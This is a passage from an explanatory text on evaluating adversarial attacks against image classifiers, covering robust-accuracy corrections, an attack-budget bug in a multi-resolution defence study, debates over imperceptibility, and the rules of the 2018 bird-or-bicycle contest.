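The model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, but this correction is only approximate. The images that the model labelled correctly may also include invalid ones, which would have to come out of the denominator too. For each of the 727 originals, there may also be a different image in the ball that keeps its label and still fools the model. If such an image always exists, the uncorrected 73.7% is right, and if it never does, all 727 count as correct and the score is 81.0%. To settle this, a tester would have to continue the attack whenever people reject an image.

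Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people themselves would score only about 90% on AutoAttack images at this budget.

Testers should also check that the images stay within the attack's limit. In 2024, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr reported near-zero accuracy for a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the result to a bug. Each round of the attack stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but rounds after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake.

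With the limit enforced, Fort, who had helped design the defence, measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. That test used a stronger version of the defence than the one the team had attacked, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Fort also showed a lecture audience two successful attack images that stayed within 8/255. Most people agreed with the model, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding, but it is weak evidence because there were only two images and the audience had to choose from a short list of classes.

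### Whether attacks need to be imperceptible

People must see an image to notice that it was altered, and they need the original to compare the two. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attacks under five kinds of limit.

| What the attacker must produce | Example |
|---|---|
| An image indistinguishable from a given original | None found |
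| An altered image with the same content as a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks unsuspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Advertising spam sent as a picture |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

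People watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with obvious cropping. In the literature's favourite example, a subtly altered stop sign confuses a self-driving car, but the attacker doesn't need to be subtle there either, since a vandal could cover the sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undiscovered for longer, but they regard this as an advantage for the attacker, not a requirement.

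The strongest argument for requiring attack images to be imperceptible applies to systems with a human operator. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people spotted most altered images with perturbations of 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. The paper argues that smaller changes are more dangerous because operators would notice the larger ones. That is reasonable where somebody inspects each image, but a web service may process millions of images that nobody sees. The trials are also evidence that some changes within the standard norm ball are visible.

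Attack images therefore shouldn't all be required to be imperceptible. For an attack on a shopping agent, it matters whether the altered photograph still shows the same product, which Lin and colleagues had their annotators check. A test like SCOOTER's is relevant when the attack would fail if a person became suspicious.

### The 2018 contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which attackers don't have to make imperceptible changes to an existing image. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its code and weights and may submit any picture. One picture that clearly shows a bird but that the model labels "bicycle", or the reverse, breaks the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

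A model may abstain on any attack image, which serves as a form of detection. To enter the contest, it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean images, so it can't win by abstaining on everything.

At least three people judge whether each attack image shows a bird or a bicycle, and they are not asked whether it has been edited. An image is accepted only if they all answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle must be complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture. Photorealistic renderings are allowed, but paintings and toys are not. Defenders can appeal to a review board if they find an accepted image ambiguous.

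Requiring all three judges to agree protects defenders from invalid images. Suppose each judge independently has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting an ambiguous picture. A majority vote would accept it 10.4% of the time, but a unanimous vote only 0.8% of the time. The rules allow ten submissions a day, so an attacker who sent ten such pictures would have a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted by majority vote, but about an 8% chance if all three judges had to agree. A unanimous vote also rejects more valid attacks. If each judge accepts a clear picture 95% of the time, all three accept it only 86% of the time, though the attacker can try again with a similar one.

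These rules work because nearly everyone can tell a bird from a bicycle. They would be much harder to apply to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of which people confuse even in ordinary photographs.

The contest was to open only after defenders had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Its GitHub page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the warm-up as still under way. Brown and colleagues stopped the warm-up's two pixel attacks themselves with a few lines of code that added random noise to the image and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. They published this "uninteresting" defence to show why attackers in the full contest had to be allowed to respond to each new model.
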